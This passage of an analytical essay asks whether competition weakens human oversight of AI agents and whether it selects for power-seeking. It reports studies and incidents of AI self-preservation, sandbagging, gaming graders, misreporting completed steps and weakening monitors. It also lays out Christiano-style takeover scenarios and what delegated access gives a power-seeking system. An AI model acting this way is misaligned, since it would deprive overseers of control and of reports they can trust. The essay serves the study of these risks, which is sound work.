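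The October data come from OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimates that, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success without intervention ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Such monitoring is a form of oversight, so agents are taking over some of the supervision as well as the work.

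OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could affect the success rate a lot even if the agent stayed the same. For example, an agent that succeeds at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another would succeed at 52% overall if a researcher delegated equal numbers of each, but about 66% if the researcher delegated three of the first kind for every one of the second.

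More than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks still failed or needed help. The September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a model. In interviews, researchers complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They seem to be supervising more and doing less of the work themselves, with less time for each agent.

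Anthropic has published a similar figure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

A mathematical project shows how far human oversight can shrink when a computer can check the result. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer can check. One researcher and dozens of agents produced it in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote none of the mathematics.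 The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. To keep up, the researcher would have had to read nearly 14 lines a second, day and night.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the project with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. One agent led and divided the work among 999 helpers, and they finished in 28.7 hours. They had an easier start because Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project. A person watching for all 28.7 hours would have had only 103 seconds for each agent.

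Lean checks every step of the proof, so a mathematician needs to confirm only that the final statement is Fermat's theorem. But Lean cannot detect whether an agent has misused the computer it runs on. Each agent therefore worked in an isolated environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the actions. These automatic checks replaced almost all human oversight, and there is no sign that a rival forced the change. Few other jobs have a checker as good as Lean, since no program can certify, for example, that a marketing campaign was honest or that a company hired the right person.

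### Signs of rivalry at the AI companies

If competition is weakening human oversight anywhere in business, the effect should be visible at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. This measures how useful the agents are, but it also suggests how much a company would lose by restricting them while its competitors did not.

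The companies' own statements are more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on their pace, though it does not specify the direction. A company that delegated work purely for convenience would have less reason to expect any change. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Such a call would be expected if each company were willing to be more cautious only if the others were too. However, such statements are easy to make, and neither company has published a comparison of its oversight with and without pressure from rivals.

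Rivalry has more clearly limited what outsiders can check. METR, the testing organisation whose data Ord used, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It measured progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that fears a race might do this for safety as well as commercial reasons, but the public cannot see the evidence in either case.

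OpenAI has also increased oversight while under competitive pressure. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, then resumed the work under tighter controls. Trust in the agents fell after a serious failure, as it should if it was based on their record, and the company accepted some delay while its rivals kept working.

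In August, OpenAI moved its new Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power OpenAI assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. But OpenAI reported that growth in work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore reduced total computing use by less than the initial drop, which may make such controls easier to keep. Much of the computing power also moved to work outside the new restrictions.

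In October the company reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened the new controls meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### Reviewers who lose practice

Counting human approvals can miss a decline in how effective each one is as oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of today's agents makes oversight harder, and that relying on agents erodes the skills oversight requires.

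A person using an agent has to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's actions is correct, safe and appropriate. The agent produces plans, reasoning, tool choices and results faster than anyone can read them, and presents them in a form that suits its own processing. Reviewers who see a recommendation first are more likely to agree with it, and after many routine requests, people stop looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

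Loss of skill makes this worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which a machine that handles the ordinary cases leaves its operator with only the rare, difficult ones, and without the practice needed to deal with them. A programmer who has not written code for a year may still have to find the fault when an agent fails, and a beginner who has always used an agent may never have learned how to find one.

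Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. Suppose an agent can present its plans in full or as a confident summary, and tired reviewers approve 90% of the full plans but 97% of the summaries, because the summaries hide some of the problems. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training will favour the summaries, and reviewers will see even fewer of the problems they need to catch. This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever what reviewers approve differs from what good judgement would approve.

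This position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from studies of older automation and essay writing, and from self-reports. It calls for more research on how these effects vary between workplaces. The increase in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users also counts somewhat against the paper's argument, since those users had not simply stopped watching. But Anthropic followed them for only a few months and did not measure whether they could still spot a serious error.

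The proposed remedies would keep reviewers thinking and in practice:

- Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it all together, keeping separate approval for consequential actions.
- Employers could plant known errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training.
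- Staff could regularly do the work without AI, take turns at reviewing, and avoid reviewing work that they would benefit from approving.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of this monitoring could turn into workplace surveillance. They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan the person must keep in mind. Better explanations would help only partly, because a tired reviewer may not read them and a wrong explanation can be persuasive.

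Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that these would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for decisions that need it. They disagree more about whether people who hand routine decisions to agents will still be good at making important ones.

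Convenience and poor design explain most of the decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Competition may matter more when a firm tries to reverse the decline. If reviewers work without AI one day in ten, the firm needs about 11% more of them to do the same amount of review, and a competitor can save that money by skipping this practice. Users may also prefer the product that interrupts them less.

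Even a skilled and attentive reviewer needs to see what a system is doing, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that this is getting harder with the most advanced models.

### Military use

Rivalry ought to matter most in war, but the public evidence there is poor. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. We cannot tell from this average how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once. Fifty teams sharing 1,000 targets would have had 72 minutes for each, and some preparation may have happened earlier.

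One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports citing US officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

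The cause is therefore still disputed. If officials did rely too much on AI, they may have done so because they were under pressure to act faster than the enemy, or because people ordinarily tend to accept what a computer recommends. An outdated map could also have misled people who checked every target carefully.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better documented. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California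 had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government's refusal of the supplier's conditions shows that a supplier may be unable to insist on a human in the loop. It does not show that the military has removed people from its decisions, because a government can reject such conditions and still require its own officers to approve every strike. The court's reasoning concerned who controls the model, not the time that human approval takes, which is the subject of the competition argument.

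### How far the shift has spread

Most of the evidence for shrinking oversight comes from programmers and AI companies, and much of the economy has hardly started using AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% used it daily. These surveys count any use of AI, including drafting an email with a chatbot and then sending it yourself, so the share of businesses that let agents act without approval must be smaller.

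Software accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of other companies' agents, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. According to a later Anthropic study, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Software companies compete hard, but programmers also dislike interruptions and can easily test an agent's work. Each of these is a reason to expect oversight to shrink first in software. Medicine or law would be a better test of whether competition reduces oversight, because checking an agent's work there can take as much expertise as doing it.

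Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions "where agents outcompete on speed or cost will become agent-only". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. If most companies see no effect, the cautious ones are probably not losing much to their rivals yet. Profits are an imperfect guide, though, because firms that all adopt the same agents may pass the savings on to customers. That would leave their profits unchanged but force a firm that still paid for human review to match their lower prices.

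## Does selection for useful agents also select for power-seeking?

A firm that switches to agents because they are faster or cheaper also helps decide which kinds of agent become common. If agents that seek power also tend to perform well at work, competition could spread power-seeking even if no one wants it. Whether this happens depends on what each stage of selection rewards and how much of an agent's behaviour people can see.

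### Training, customers and markets

Selection begins in training. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's attempts at a task, and training on those scores strengthens some parts of the model and weakens others. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, calls these parts "cognitive patterns", meaning computations that influence what a model does. Developers then choose which models to release, and users choose which ones to keep using. Markets favour the firms that make the most money from their models or from the agents they use.

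| Who or what selects | What it selects among | What it rewards | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Patterns inside one model | A high score | Whatever the grader checks, over a vast number of attempts |
| Developers and users | Whole models | Good test results, useful work and few visible problems | Tests before release and ordinary use afterwards |
| Markets | Firms | Profit | Prices, quality and public scandals |

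People can only partly see why a model behaves well, for example by reading the reasoning it writes down. The stages of selection can also conflict. For example, a developer might hold back a high-scoring model because it lied in tests, and then lose customers to a rival that released a similar one.

Even without hidden motives, users may select for something other than what they want. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of deployed copies, or successive versions, of one agent. In each round, people reward either the assigned task or a competing objective, and the choice is the same for every copy. In the simplest case, copies that do what is rewarded multiply at the same rate, and the rest leave no successors. If people reward the task 90% of the time, a family whose copies always do the task will die out the first time people reward the competing objective. The family that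 grows fastest in the long run does the task 90% of the time and pursues the competing objective the other 10%.

### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training could favour systems that seek influence. Training searches through many possible *policies*, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. Once the search includes policies that understand the world in detail, it may find some that seek influence for themselves. Such a policy would have reason to perform well, because people deploy and consult high-scoring models and trust them with resources. Its score would not distinguish it from a policy that aimed only to do the job.

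Christiano wrote "I don't know" about how often training would find influence-seeking policies. He worried because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is a narrower target. He saw reason for reassurance in how gradually training changes successful policies. A model might learn to do roughly the right thing while it was still too unsophisticated to score well by seeking influence, and later training would then build on that.

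He did not find this fully reassuring. A model might become sophisticated before it perfectly grasped its intended goal, and a little more influence-seeking could then raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Overall, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

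Christiano meant the argument to apply beyond training, to engineers who adjust an automated company by trial and error or to a whole economy of interacting agents. It does not depend on the sort of sudden breakdown he went on to describe.

### When a trait spreads

Christiano's influence-seeker does *as well* as an honest worker, which is not enough to make it more common. An equation borrowed from population genetics makes this clearer. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of a model's attempts, its odds are p/(1 − p), and in a simple model of reinforcement learning

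change in the logarithm of the odds per step = k × g

Here *g* is how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, and *k* depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose a behaviour's advantage doubles its odds every 100 steps. If it starts in one attempt in 1,000, it will reach half of all attempts after about 1,000 steps, and if it starts in one in a million, it will take about 2,000. A rare behaviour with an advantage therefore takes longer to spread, but it still spreads provided it occurs at all. If *g* is zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was.

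Taken strictly, Christiano's argument explains why training might fail to remove influence-seeking. For influence-seeking to spread, it must also score better than honest work. A faulty grader could give it that advantage. If the grader accepts code that merely looks correct, a system that studies the grader can outscore one that tries to write correct code.

Variety in the training environments is another possible source. Suppose there are 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets reinforced in 1% of attempts, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all of them. Even if the trick gives ten times the advantage where it works, it would then get only a tenth as much reinforcement overall.

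Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research give a more formal account in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). They introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

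An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. In it, reward-seeking can start out rarer than the alternatives and still dominate if training is diverse enough. For each tenfold cut in its starting probability, training diversity must increase by a roughly constant factor to compensate. Customers want general-purpose agents, and varied training is a natural way to make them, so commercial demand could encourage reward-seeking even though nobody asks for it.

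The same mathematics can help developers prevent bad behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a similar equation to predict how a language model would change. The model's developers fitted the learning constant to a single training run, and the predicted gains in different parts of the reward then correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began, they also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This suggests that developers can often select against a bad trait if they first notice and measure it.

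### Does power help with every goal?

Christiano's worry that many goals lead to influence-seeking is a version of *instrumental convergence*. This is the claim that some things, such as power, help with so many goals that we can expect agents to pursue them even if we don't know what the agents ultimately want. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tried to state the claim precisely and see how much of it he could prove.

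In Tarsney's framework, an agent makes a series of choices that lead, partly by chance, to one of at least three outcomes. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the agent is an *expected-utility maximiser*, which gives each outcome a value and always picks the option with the highest average value. He also assumes that the agent's goals are random. No outcome is more likely in advance to be the one it values, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the probability that it is indifferent to everything is zero.

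Tarsney proves that if one position offers every option that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more options. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, so that it can improve its prospects whatever it values, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. This gives some support to the idea that agents will try to survive, since a destroyed agent has no choices left.

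Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's objection that if power is defined as the ability to achieve your ends, it is useful by definition. Tarsney accepts that his first proofs are fairly elementary. He also notes that real choices rarely satisfy the proofs' conditions, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another.

Tarsney's main negative result is a proof that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions with such a trade-off and still predict which one random agents will tend to choose. A forecaster would therefore need to know something about the agents' goals. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, which leaves about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid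 one disaster prefers the first position, which makes that certain instead of 92% likely. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

Near-absolute power is an exception, because being able to make almost any outcome almost certain is useful whatever an agent's goals. Tarsney thinks most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting, unless the drawbacks of trying to get it were too great or they could already expect to do nearly as well without it. But if an agent is one of many with similar power, and trying to seize more is risky, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about its behaviour.

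The assumption of random goals limits the result further. Training and testing do not pick goals at random, although they may not pick them accurately, so what is true of most possible goals is a poor guide to the goals that trained systems will have. Tarsney leaves open whether future systems will have goals that make them disinclined to seek power. He also points out that power need not come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends orders pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, they all have complete power over the toppings.

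### From an assigned task to seeking power

An agent can pursue its task very effectively without trying to gain power beyond it. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sorts the other prerequisites for seeking such power into three groups.

- **Agency.** The system can make and compare plans, its plans actually drive its behaviour, and it sticks to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to consider a plan for gaining or keeping power in ways people did not intend, which Carlsmith calls "going rogue".
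- **Motivation.** The system cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to get the power and then use it.
- **Incentives.** Given everything else it cares about and the options it has, going rogue looks better to it than its best alternative.

Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions. Developers aim for most of them, because an agent that can run a week-long project has to plan, follow through and be motivated by the result.

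Commercial demand is a weaker explanation for long time horizons. An agent that must finish some code in ten minutes may have no time to break into extra computers and use them, even if they would help. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future. But some jobs require planning years ahead, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. A system might also acquire a long-term aim by accident, for example if it learned to avoid harm and treated preventing harm in the distant future as part of its job.

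Carlsmith is least confident about incentives. He compares an AI system to an employee who could hack her company's payment system, steal $10 million and go on the run. Roughly, she will try it if

chance of success × (value of the prize − dislike of the means) − chance of failure × dislike of failing > value of staying honest

Suppose she values the money, and the life on the run that comes with it, at 10. She puts her dislike of lying and stealing at 3, her dislike of failing at 8 and the value of keeping her job at 4. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth −0.5 to her, which is less than her job is worth, so she stays honest. She would steal only if the chance of success were above 80%. If a pay rise increased the value of her job to 6, the chance would have to be above 93%.

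An AI system could therefore have some reason to seek power but a better reason to do its job. Its developers can make that more likely by changing what it values, which Carlsmith calls *motivation control*, or what it is able to do, which he calls *option control*. Delegation makes option control harder because an agent with access to bank accounts and servers may have a much better chance of seizing power than the same agent without them, even if its goals have not changed.

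Selection for usefulness thus meets most of the agency conditions and some of the motivation ones. Whether selection also creates the incentives depends on the agent's other values and how well people guard what the agent can reach. The experiments below test parts of this list, but none gives a model a realistic chance to gain large-scale power.

### Models that side with their grader

The most direct evidence that training can spread an unintended motive concerns *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. *Reward hacking*, by contrast, means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with a program that learned to spin a boat in circles because doing so scored well. The program was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had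 no concept of a grader. A model that notices it could cheat on a coding test, but does the work properly because it decides a grader would probably catch it, is reward-seeking even though it does what its designers wanted.

Good behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

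The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots favored the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

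Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. This time the documents described the grader as valuing honesty and OpenAI's leadership as valuing finishing the task, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
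|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before the researchers trained it on the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The 9% is more informative because it shows that the late snapshot nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

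Training a model to cheat made reward-seeking stronger. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to reward hack. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the reward-hacking version.

Other models may not behave this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3's training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were nearly all coding. A model that thinks about graders while it writes code might not do so in conversation.

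Højmark and colleagues distinguish a *terminal* reward-seeker, for which approval is the final aim, from an *instrumental* one, which seeks approval to protect some other objective, perhaps by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The instrumental kind is close to what Christiano had in mind, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. A model that breaks a promise in order to pass a coding test may care about nothing beyond the test, in which case it lacks the long time horizon on Carlsmith's list. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to take over the process that scores it. That aim would still be much narrower than power over society, and o3 did not attempt such a takeover in these tests.

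### Agents that hold on to access

A more direct test of power-seeking is whether an agent will give up something it already has. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks, and will lose its job as a result. The paper defines "self-preservation" as any attempt by an agent to block, stall or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, regardless of the motive. A second AI model judged each agent's behaviour, and the researchers also checked a log of its actions against fixed rules.

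Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the step the person needed never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The resistance rate was highest, at 69%, for requests to give up access or computing power, and every model resisted in at least some of these episodes. Seizure includes keeping power that people are trying to withdraw, so this result is more relevant to it than the shutdown results, which were near the middle. However, some types of decision had only two scenarios, so their rates could depend heavily on the details of those scenarios.

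Zhang and colleagues then changed the scenarios to see what the agents were protecting. Agents blocked the required step in 24% of episodes when the consequence was permanent deletion, and in 12% when it was restriction. On a short knowledge test, they gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. At least some of the behaviour therefore depended on what would happen to the agent itself.

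In other cases the agent seemed to be protecting its work or other people. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut that would remove an ordinary software tool (64%) at least as often as one that would remove the agent (51%).

An agent that keeps its memory to save a clinic's notes has a reason to refuse when someone decides to switch it off. This is a problem even though the agent is not trying to gain power in general. The competition argument, however, depends on agents also wanting more access for later, which does not follow from wanting to keep the access needed for one job.

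Zhang and colleagues may also have overcounted self-preservation. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. They counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision. In most discussions of human oversight, an agent that asks a person before deciding its own future would be behaving well. Without these cases, the model's rate would be about 35%.

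The tests were also artificial. One AI model played every person and stayed silent after handing over the decision, although a real manager would probably notice that nothing had happened and ask again. Two of the three models whose private reasoning the researchers could read described almost every episode as a test. Both still showed self-preservation, and telling agents that they were being evaluated reduced the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Suspicion of being tested therefore probably does not explain most of the behaviour, but the same agents might behave differently if they had real access to lose.

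### Would customers reject disobedient agents?

Customers have a reason to reject an agent that will not give up its access, because an agent that ignores instructions can lose data, break the law or waste their time. If they switch to more obedient products, competition should reduce power-seeking. Developers have the same incentive when they choose what to train for and what to release.

Some evidence fits this objection. Gemini 4 Argon showed far less self-preservation than the same company's older Gemini 3.1 Pro, although two models cannot establish a trend. Developers can also train for good behaviour directly. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could strengthen traits such as truthfulness and *corrigibility* (accepting correction), and that the improvement carried over to other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the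 main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspected that their training data was not good enough and that newer models had less room to improve.

The reply is that selection acts only on behaviour that people or the programs they use can detect. Christiano argued that if developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. A similar problem already arises in ordinary training. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

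Some models have already changed their behaviour because of how an observer might judge it. Højmark and colleagues describe an incident from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The researchers also found models that recognised a reward-seeking test and sided with the users because they expected graders to reward that.

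Agents' statements to people can be equally misleading. In the self-preservation experiment, the agents' words matched their actions in only 43% of cases where they resisted. In another 35%, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, and in 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step. A customer who read only the conversation would often have thought the agent had obeyed.

More testing helps only if different tests catch different systems. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models are influence-seekers and that a safety test catches half of them. If two more tests each catch half of those that remain, influence-seekers will make up about 1.4% of the models that pass all three. But the five that passed the first test may have passed because they could recognise tests in general. They would then pass the others too, and influence-seekers would make up 5.3% of the approved models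 no matter how many similar tests the developer added.

Customers are even less likely to notice rare problems. If an agent abuses its access in one session out of 100,000, a firm that runs 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. A developer whose agent runs 100 million sessions could find about 1,000 cases, if it can monitor the sessions and detect the abuse. Markets can punish the developer only if those cases become public.

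Selecting for obedience still has some use, even if an agent behaves well only when it might get caught. Such an agent will behave well most of the time, and hiding a separate aim may take effort that lowers its score. No one has shown that a model in ordinary use is hiding a long-term plan to gain power. But customers have not been able to select for how an agent behaves when it has more power and less supervision.

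Customers may also reward some disobedience without realising it. An agent that quietly gives itself an extra permission may, like the corner-cutting agents in Hendrycks's story, finish sooner than one that stops to ask, and the customer may see only the finished work.

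## How could delegated power become seized power?

No one has yet seen people come to depend on an AI agent with a hidden aim, so accounts of what would follow are hypothetical. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes influence-seeking AI systems that cooperate for years, then stop once people could no longer recover from losing them. He meant to show what happens if developers fail to build systems that try to do what people intend. He told a commenter that his median expectation was that developers would do this well enough to avoid catastrophe.

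### Christiano's sequence

At the start of the sequence, AI systems already do much of the work of companies, police forces and governments, and people judge them by measures such as profit and reported crime. These measures improve while people slowly lose track of the conditions they are supposed to reflect. An investor might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but rely on advisers who only make the spending look effective. By then, people have lost a good deal of control without any AI system having to seize it.

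Some of these systems seek influence. At first they earn money for their owners and give reasonable advice on policy, as honest systems do, so people consult them more often.

Occasionally a system fails visibly. Christiano's examples are an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to decommission it. People fix each problem as it appears, but he thought this success could leave them worse prepared, because a society that promptly fixes small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and people may not commit to a thorough solution without a clear warning.

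In Karnofsky's story *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, developers train their AI against every theft or lie they discover, and incidents become rarer. But the training may only have replaced "steal whenever possible" with "steal when nobody will ever find out", which requires planning further ahead. When someone at an AI company points to a chart of falling incidents as evidence of safety, a colleague answers that cleverer and more patient systems would produce the same chart.

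Meanwhile people keep handing over work to automated systems, and eventually society could not recover if many of them failed together. Christiano thought avoiding this would take a large and expensive effort to rely less on machines, and that a state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Once society could no longer recover from such a failure, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from controlling what remains after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

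He expected people to lose control during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that would be the first moment when recovery was impossible. In this scenario, a few systems misbehave in response to a local shock and make it worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike any they met in training and fail too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Many of the failing systems could be ordinary software with no hidden aims. But unlike in an ordinary disaster, influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people can no longer get rid of them.

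Christiano also described a version without violence. As armies, police forces and government offices automate, leaders' control comes to depend on a system with many parts. One day military leaders "might issue an order and find it is ignored". They would probably panic and respond forcefully, but their response would have to go through the same system. He told a commenter that he expected failure soon after it becomes possible, rather than only once robot armies could defeat a united humanity.

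Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, suggested another version in the comments. Human organisations get harder to coordinate as they grow, but companies run by AI might merge completely, by combining their goals and becoming copies of each other. In his scenario, some countries would forbid such mergers for safety or ideological reasons, but others would allow them for the competitive advantage, until a single AI system controlled a whole economy. That system would eventually become decisively more powerful than the rest of humanity and act against it.

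Christiano regarded Dai's version as one of many ways the details could differ without changing the outline. But it requires only one system to stop cooperating, while Christiano's requires many to do so at about the same time. Competition also plays a larger part in Dai's version, because rivalry between countries removes the last barriers between their companies' AI systems.

### What delegation supplies

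Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system that seeks power will get it. Stealing money, hacking into computers and developing weapons are all difficult, and other people and AI systems would be trying to prevent them. Delegation gives a system some power in advance, so it would need to take less by these means.

| What delegation supplies | An agent that already has a job | A system that starts with nothing |
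|---|---|---|
| Access | Has permissions on the networks where it works | Has to break in |
| Resources | Has a budget and computers to run on | Has to earn, borrow or steal them |
| Automated infrastructure | Sends instructions to machines that follow them | Has to find a way to control the machines or the people who run them |
| Trust | Has a long record of good work | Has to overcome suspicion |
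| Fewer people able to take over | Works where staff have left or lost practice | Faces staff who can do the job without it |

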